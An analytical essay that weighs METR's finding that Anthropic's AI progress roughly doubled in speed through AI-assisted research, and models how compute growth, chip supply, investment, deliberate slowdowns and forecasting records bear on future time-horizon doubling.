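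METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Taking all its evidence together, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Team members disagreed, but most held this view.

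The case for a sustained speed-up depends on unreleased models. With public models alone, as Zvi concedes, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR could add three internal models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. The estimated speed-up was at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. It rose to 1.9 times once METR included the newest models.

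If progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, later models would stay about 5.8 points above the old trend line. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate would put them about 12 points above it after a year. That difference is large enough to see in the results of a few models.

Part of the 1.9-fold speed-up may still come from a one-time jump. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez reports Ord's objection that Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run, and that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for the resulting jump. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year's gain is about 26 points. Without the 5.8-point jump, it is about 20, or 1.5 times the old yearly gain. Ord's correction therefore accounts for only about half of the speed-up.

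This speed-up is separate from the one that came with reasoning models. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the old rate already includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and most of the early gains from RL.

If time horizons had followed the AECI, a four-month doubling time would have fallen to about two months. METR's 3.6-month average for public models does not show such a fall, but it covers several years and excludes the three models whose results showed the change most clearly.

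### METR's case for AI-assisted research

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez, METR thought that causes such as a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but that none of them could explain why it had lasted.

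On the simplest reading, Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its old pace. Without AI assistance, it would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace.

The speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, which fits the idea that AI help has kept progress fast. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research work that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. Staff told METR that most of the benefit still came from AI helping people rather than working alone.

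However, an unrelated change that began in October 2025 would produce the same timing. METR reached its 80% by weighing many kinds of evidence and did not run an experiment in which some teams worked without AI. The figure is a judgment by people who saw the data and should carry less weight than the 1.9.

### How solid is the finding?

Outsiders can't check most of METR's case because Anthropic redacted so much of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the AECI scores are the part of METR's case that happened not to be redacted, not its main basis. METR says the hidden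 evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also says the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

The size of the speed-up depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's analyses, most of them near two. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its earlier models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the catch-up explanation on public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced by it.

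The old rate may also have been unusually low, as METR acknowledges. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter higher than METR measured, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to about 1.5.

Another limitation is that the AECI consists mostly of tasks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate progress on other work. It can also understate progress. METR notes that scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems. A benchmark can't show much of that kind of advance if models already get most of its questions right.

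Anthropic's position moved towards METR's during the autumn. The company has a threshold for AI that speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, it said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

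McCandlish said in response to the November assessment that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress within weeks. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic then stated in a stock-market filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. The filing shows that the company accepts something close to METR's estimate, but it is weak independent confirmation because the filing and the estimate rely on the same internal data.

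### Compute can matter without growing faster

METR's finding about training compute is easy to misread as a finding that compute did not matter. Suppose that in one year compute adds 10 points to a company's index and better methods add 5. The next year, compute again adds 10 and better methods add 18:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| From growth in training compute | 10 points | 10 points |
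| From better methods and data | 5 points | 18 points |
| Total | 15 points | 28 points |

Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, and better methods account for all of the speed-up. But compute still supplies more than a third of the later year's gain, so if the company stopped expanding its training runs, growth would fall from 28 points a year to 18.

Mythos Preview could have come from a very large training run without compute growing any faster than before, because companies often enlarge their runs in steps. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows fivefold in 14 months. A company could therefore train models of the same size for 14 months, then train one with five times the compute, and still be on its old trend.

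METR's statement also covers only training. Researchers use compute for experiments too, and AI agents use it to write code and analyse results. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Testing ten ideas instead of one takes more compute unless each experiment is smaller. Some of what looks like software progress may therefore depend on using more compute for experiments and agents.

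### From eight times the code to faster research

Evidence on individual researchers is a separate check on METR's estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, tried to work out what the figure implies. He wanted to know the "researcher uplift", meaning how many times more research each person produces with AI than without it. His simplest model is a Cobb–Douglas function, which economists use for output that needs more than one input:

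Y = cᵝ · n¹⁻ᵝ

Y is research output, c is the amount of code, n is everything else a researcher does, and β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. If n stays the same and code increases eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8ᵝ. If β is one half, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

The answer might seem to depend on how easily code can replace other work. If a researcher must think for an hour about every experiment, faster coding helps only so much. If more code can substitute for careful thought, it helps a great deal. Kwa varied this and found that it hardly mattered:

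| Can code replace other work? | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

This is because all three cases must produce the same eightfold rise in code. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people spend less time coding as it gets faster, so producing that much more code takes an enormous speed-up and leaves researchers a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, people spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to eight.

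Kwa then assumed that AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, which lowered the estimated uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

The main weakness is that AI may write more lines of code than a person would to do the same job. In a METR trial with open-source developers in early 2025, access to AI multiplied the lines added per task by somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.8, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to about two. Researchers may also use AI to write programs that add little to the research and that they would not have bothered to write by hand. Some may enjoy coding with AI and do too much of it.

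### Did the code arrive in time?

A more productive researcher doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rule suggested by Greenblatt:

overall pace = (researcher uplift)⁰·⁵⁵ × (growth in compute)⁰·⁴⁵

With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.5 multiplies the overall pace by about 1.7. METR's 80% figure implies that AI assistance had multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.6. The agreement is encouraging because the two estimates start from different evidence, but it is partly luck, since Kwa's figure is for the spring and METR's is for October, and they use different starting periods.

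Applying Kwa's simplest model to the quarterly code figures gives a rough history:

| Quarter | Code per person | Researcher uplift | Overall pace at fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.6 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 times |

These figures are probably too high, because they take every line of code at face value. Even if they are accurate, AI assistance was too weak in late 2025 to double the pace of progress. That supports METR's view that something else played a large part at first, which could include the human-made advance behind Mythos Preview. By spring, AI assistance could account for most of a doubling.

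An outside estimate from before Mythos Preview is lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. By Greenblatt's rule, a 1.6-times speed-up makes the overall pace only 1.3 times as fast, and that assumes the rest of a researcher's work sped up as much as the engineering.

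Staff give much higher figures. In a March 2026 poll, the median answer at Anthropic was that AI had raised people's output fourfold. By October, users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because they were informal and people answered quickly. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

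Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold productivity gain would require AI to be as useful as letting every employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. The post describes this as very unlikely. A person who finishes one task four times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to run or a colleague to reply.

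### How strong is the feedback?

Whether AI-assisted research can keep accelerating depends on how well extra research labour makes up for limited compute. Greenblatt's rule assumes that it does so moderately well, so the overall pace keeps rising as researchers become more productive. Suppose instead that labour and compute are poor substitutes, with the same weights as before:

overall pace = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45/K)

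L is the researcher uplift and K is the growth in compute. When compute is fixed, K is 1, and the pace cannot exceed 1/0.45, or 2.2 times the original, however productive researchers become.

| Researcher uplift | Overall pace, Greenblatt's rule | Overall pace, poor substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.0 times |
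| 40 times | 7.6 times | 2.2 times |

The doubling that METR found doesn't show which column is more accurate. If AI assistance alone had doubled the pace, the uplift would have to be about 3.5 under Greenblatt's rule, which is in line with Kwa's analysis if code output kept growing over the summer. With poor substitutes, the uplift would have to be about 11, close to what Anthropic's staff reported in October. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 40, higher than the figure in either column.

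The two columns imply very different forecasts. Under Greenblatt's rule, better AI systems would keep raising the pace even if Anthropic bought no more chips. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, Anthropic may already be near the limit of what better AI assistance can do without more compute. Adding compute would then help much more than under Greenblatt's rule. With an uplift of 12, tripling compute would raise the pace from 2.0 to 5.1 times the original, whereas under Greenblatt's rule it would multiply the pace by only 1.6.

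In models of economic growth, discoveries also usually get harder to make. Suppose each new generation of AI takes 30% more research effort than the one before. If it also makes research 46% faster, as a doubling of researcher uplift would under Greenblatt's rule, the next generation arrives about 11% sooner. If it makes research only 20% faster, the next generation takes 8% longer. Without more compute, the feedback sustains itself only if each generation increases the speed of research by more than the difficulty of the next generation rises. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham model this question in a paper summarised in METR's *Notes*.

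Companies keep adding compute, which makes fast progress easier to sustain than in those examples. Kwa estimates that their compute grows about threefold a year. Greenblatt's rule implies that this growth raises effective research input about 1.6-fold every year, roughly as much as AI assistance had added in total by spring 2026. METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would stop further progress within 12 months. But it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of those limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

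## What would bring slower doubling back?

The doubling time would probably return to seven months only if growth in AI compute fell by at least half. Limits on chip supply alone are unlikely to cause that soon, but a loss of financing or a deliberate slowdown could. Public results up to November 2026 showed no clear sign of a return, and some forecasters expected AI-assisted research to shorten the doubling time further.

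### Adding up software and compute

The simplest way to see what would slow the trend is to divide each year's growth into two parts:

doublings per year = doublings from software + doublings from compute

A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.33 doublings a year. If software accounts for 46% of them, it contributes 1.53 a year and compute contributes 1.80. Halving compute growth would leave 2.43 doublings a year, or one every 4.9 months. Stopping compute growth entirely would leave 1.53, or one every 7.8 months. A return to a seven-month doubling time, or 1.71 doublings a year, would require compute's contribution to fall to 0.18, a tenth of what it is now.

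The 46% is the figure used by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It relies on an estimate of software progress by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, a system's horizon Y depends on its training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of its algorithms:

growth in Y = ε · (growth in C + growth in A)

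Growth here means growth in the logarithm, and ε measures how strongly the horizon responds to compute. To estimate ε, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models within a family share nearly the same training methods. They found an ε of about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families well, but the gains began to level off at the largest sizes. They also inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them.

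Given that ε, METR's trend implies that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. Tadepalli set this against growth in training compute of 4.5-fold a year, which gives a software share of ln 3.5 / (ln 3.5 + ln 4.5), or 0.46. Two other methods gave 0.40 and 0.52. The estimate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain that the share could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.71:

| Software share | Doubling time if compute growth halves | Doubling time if compute growth stops | Fall in compute growth needed for seven months |
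|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 5.5 months | 11.6 months | 70% |
| 0.46 | 4.9 months | 7.8 months | 90% |
| 0.71 | 4.2 months | 5.1 months | Not possible through compute alone |

Halving compute growth means going from 4.5-fold a year to about 2.1-fold. A 90% fall would leave growth of only 16% a year.

The highest share may be the most realistic for 2026, because the 46% applies to the years of the slower trend. With an ε of 0.45, training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year adds about one doubling a year. That was more than half of the total when horizons doubled every seven months, but it is 30% of 3.33 doublings a year, which leaves 70% for everything else. But that 70% includes the expansion of RL and longer reasoning as well as better methods, so part of it could fade even if researchers keep finding improvements at the same rate.

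### Software progress needs compute too

The table assumes that software progress continues unchanged when compute growth slows. That is optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that experiment compute is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows steadily, software progress (the growth rate of A) settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. So if training and experiment compute both grow half as fast, software progress slows by half, and the horizon also grows half as fast.

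The next table keeps the software share at 0.46 and varies how strongly software responds:

| Effect of slower compute growth on software | Compute growth halves | Compute growth stops | Fall needed for seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 months | 7.8 months | 90% |
| Software slows by half as much, in percentage terms | 5.9 months | 15.7 months | 63% |
| Software slows by the same percentage | 7.2 months | Horizons stop growing | 49% |

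Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress. Halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 6.5 months.

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Whitfill and colleagues based their result on horizons and compute both having grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Horizons have since grown about twice as fast, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If horizon growth always stayed in proportion to compute growth, that speed-up would not have happened. The model also assumes that AI researchers will not make up for a shortage of compute.

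Their forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. It puts one-month horizons at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because more of the growth needed to reach one month falls in the slow period.

But the forecast started from a seven-month doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026 to a month of work (167 hours) in nine or ten months. The 50% milestone would arrive in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

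### How fast can compute keep growing?

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training runs have been. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). The total stock has grown faster, at an estimated rate of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), but that is still below the 4.5-fold annual growth of training runs.

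The largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of AI chips only by using a larger share of it. Suppose the largest run uses 5% of the world's AI chips. If the size of that run grows 4.5-fold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the run would need every chip in about five years. Growth would have to slow well before then, since companies also need chips to serve their customers.

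If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of chip supply, the doubling time would lengthen noticeably. It would be about 4.6 months with software progress unchanged, or 5.9 months if software progress slowed by the same percentage as compute growth. Both are still shorter than the earlier seven months.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power, measured as ordinary 8-bit computation, grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Capacity for running agents matters for training as well as for customers, because in RL a model has to attempt a great many tasks.

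Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. Moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 multiplied agent capacity per chip by eight, but the next step, to Vera Rubin, should multiply it by only about 2.2, according to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). These capacities are calculated, and the GB300 reached about half its calculated figure in a test with one large open model.

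Electricity could become a tighter limit than chips. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) treats compute as energy multiplied by efficiency, the amount of compute per unit of energy. If efficiency doubles every two years, as in Lu's baseline, compute can grow 4.5-fold a year only if energy use grows 3.2-fold. A developer that uses one gigawatt today would need ten in two years for runs of the same duration. If efficiency doubled every year, it would still need five.

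Larger investments also take longer to produce usable compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the delay at about six months when a company buys up to $1 billion worth of chips, and at one to two years for a $3 billion data centre. A very large site with its own power plant takes two to three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. If a company waits until each investment has proved worthwhile before making one ten times as large, a one-year delay allows tenfold growth a year, but a four-year delay allows only 1.8-fold.

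Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). All of them except Microsoft now spend more on it than their operations bring in, so they need outside money. A year earlier, the companies' ability to pay from their own profits had been a main argument that AI was not a bubble.

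Analysts expect the five companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. Keeping up 118% yearly growth would take about $1.8 trillion, so spending could rise by a very large amount and still grow more slowly than before. Compute could still grow faster than spending as chips improve, but the companies would have less money to make up for any delay in those improvements.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 made outside money more expensive. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the main index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. But Understanding AI found that revenue had grown faster than investment, and Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

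Any effect on time horizons would take a while to appear, because companies had already ordered the chips and begun building the data centres for training their next models. If they cancelled new projects at the end of 2026, most of the missing capacity would have come into use in 2028 or later.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies or governments could also choose to slow AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. In November Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, as Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Political support for restrictions may be growing. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and many candidates in that election opposed new data centres.

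A temporary pause could be mistaken for a return to the old trend. If horizons double every 3.6 months but all development stops for half a year, they will double 1.7 times that year instead of 3.3. A line fitted to that year would show a doubling time of 7.2 months, but growth the next year could be as fast as before the pause, or faster if companies had kept adding chips during it.

A permanent cut in compute would slow progress more than an end to its growth. In one 2026 model, a company that cuts its research compute by nine-tenths and then freezes it progresses about six times more slowly than one that only freezes it, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to eight times. The company that makes the cut keeps the models it has already trained, but it has only a tenth as much compute for testing new methods and training models that use them.

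The effect of a limit also depends on what it limits. OpenAI has proposed pacing the industry by how well models predict text after pretraining, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. A limit on this measure alone would have done little to prevent the first speed-up, because OpenAI's models hardly improved on it during that period. Companies could respond by putting more effort into RL.

### Signs of a return

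Several measurements could show a return to slower growth, and some of them could also indicate its cause:

| What to watch | Latest evidence | Reading that favours slower doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost at the horizon | About 3% of human cost on METR's tasks, with no upward trend | The percentage rises with each generation of models |
| RL's share of training compute | About half for Grok 4, unknown for most leading models | The share levels off, and later models improve more slowly |
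| Horizons at a fixed token budget | Doubling every 4.7 months on AISI's cybersecurity exercises | Horizons stay flat unless the budget rises |
| Anthropic's unreleased models | Index scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | New models gain about 14 points a year instead of about 26 |
| Rental price of AI chips | Up 30% over four months in early 2026 | The price again falls by about 30% a year |

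RL's share is informative only alongside later horizon results. If the share levels off and horizons still double in less than four months, the catch-up in RL was not what kept growth fast. If growth instead slows within a generation or two, the catch-up explanation becomes much stronger.

For the token test, evaluators should set each task's token limit in proportion to the time the task takes a human, because a fixed limit per task gets tighter as tasks get longer.

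The rental price of chips is on the list because Todd argues that if AI systems could do more valuable work with each chip, companies should be willing to pay more, which should raise the price towards the value of that work. But a chip shortage would also raise the price, and it would tend to slow progress. A rising price is therefore ambiguous, while a steep fall would suggest that demand for AI work was not keeping up with supply.

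The newest public result does not support a slowdown. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5, released about 15 months earlier, scored 24 points lower. The gain is roughly 19 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 since late 2024. The comparison uses only two models, so it is better evidence against a sharp slowdown than for a new acceleration.

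### How many models would reveal a slowdown?

One disappointing model would be weak evidence that doubling has slowed. As Todd points out about Claude Mythos Preview, a single result barely changes the best estimate of a trend when the results are this uncertain.

How many are needed depends on how far models usually fall from the trend line. Suppose the old trend and the date of the slowdown are both known exactly. The standard error of the estimated change in slope is then

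σ / √(t₁² + t₂² + … + tₙ²)

Here σ is a model's typical distance from the line, in doublings, and t₁ to tₙ are the times from the slowdown to the release of each new model. A change must be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level.

If the doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months to seven, growth falls by 0.135 doublings a month. Suppose models scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation (σ) of half a doubling, so that a typical model is about 40% above the line or 30% below it. With a new leading model every two months, the first four after the slowdown begins would give the estimated change in growth a standard error of 0.5 / √(4 + 16 + 36 + 64), or 0.046. The change is 2.9 times that, which is just enough to detect the slowdown.

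| Doubling time changes from 3.6 months to | If σ is half a doubling | If σ is one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 models, over 8 months | 7 models, over 14 months |
| 4.9 months | 6 models, over 12 months | 10 models, over 20 months |

These are minimums because nobody knows in advance when the slowdown will begin, the old trend is uncertain, and an error in METR's tasks can affect several models at once.

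Waiting helps detect a slowdown more than a burst of releases does, because the gap between the old and new trends widens every month. In the formula, one model released a year after the slowdown counts as much as 36 models released two months after it. A halving of compute growth that had no effect on software could therefore go undetected for a year or more.

### The case for even faster doubling

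AI-assisted research could speed up software progress enough to fully offset a slowdown in compute growth. With a software share of 0.46, software progress would need to become about 60% faster to make up for a halving of compute growth. If the pace of software progress doubled, horizons would double every three months even with compute growth halved, and every two and a half months if compute growth continued unchanged.

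In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's findings at Anthropic to estimate that AI assistance was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They work at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly an AI system that a company would prefer on its own to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

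They reached the first forecast in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity | Mid-2028 |
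| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first, second and fourth methods do not include any further speed-up from automation, so the forecast of 2027 or 2028 doesn't depend on an accelerating feedback loop. But the methods share much of their evidence, most of it from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The full model is especially sensitive to METR's estimate. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the model's most aggressive version. This could mean that the model was too cautious, or that the estimate of the speed-up is too high.

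Others interpret the same evidence more cautiously. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that METR's public report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

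Tadepalli's paper addresses the harder question of whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. For that to happen, the range of research tasks AI can do would have to grow fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't limit progress. The compute needed to run AI would also have to fall fast enough for a fixed number of chips to run enough AI researchers for increasingly difficult problems.

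The second condition is closer to its threshold than the first. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient to run, just above the twofold improvement needed. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the data. Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability, because the result depends heavily on the chosen ranges.

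The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which is the only limit on algorithmic progress in Whitfill and colleagues' main model. Whether slower compute growth would bring back slower doubling depends on how well AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments, and we can't learn that from either model.

### How past forecasts have done

Forecasters who expected growth to slow have done badly so far. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

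Most forecasters expected AI systems to reach three hours on METR's 80% horizon by the end of 2026, but the systems reached it in April. Todd forecast six hours, which appeared to be on track. He also forecast a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but models had scored 94% by September. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or revert to the slower one, so he often chose a number halfway between the two. Progress then followed the faster trend.

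This record is a reason to doubt any confident prediction that doubling times will soon return to seven months. It is weaker evidence about 2027 and beyond, because all the forecasts covered the same short period and were wrong for the same reason, which was that growth stayed fast. A compute slowdown could likewise make forecasts of continued fast growth wrong all at once.

Predictions of very rapid acceleration have not been fully accurate either. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%. They also expected growth in training compute and human research staff to slow, which would delay the scenario further unless AI-assisted research made up the difference.

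The group's forecasts have changed quickly since then. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI system that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group hardly changed its dates in August, but moved them much earlier in November.

The group also relies less on time horizons now. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an AI system would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers' work. So slower doubling on METR's tasks would not necessarily lead them to expect automation much later.
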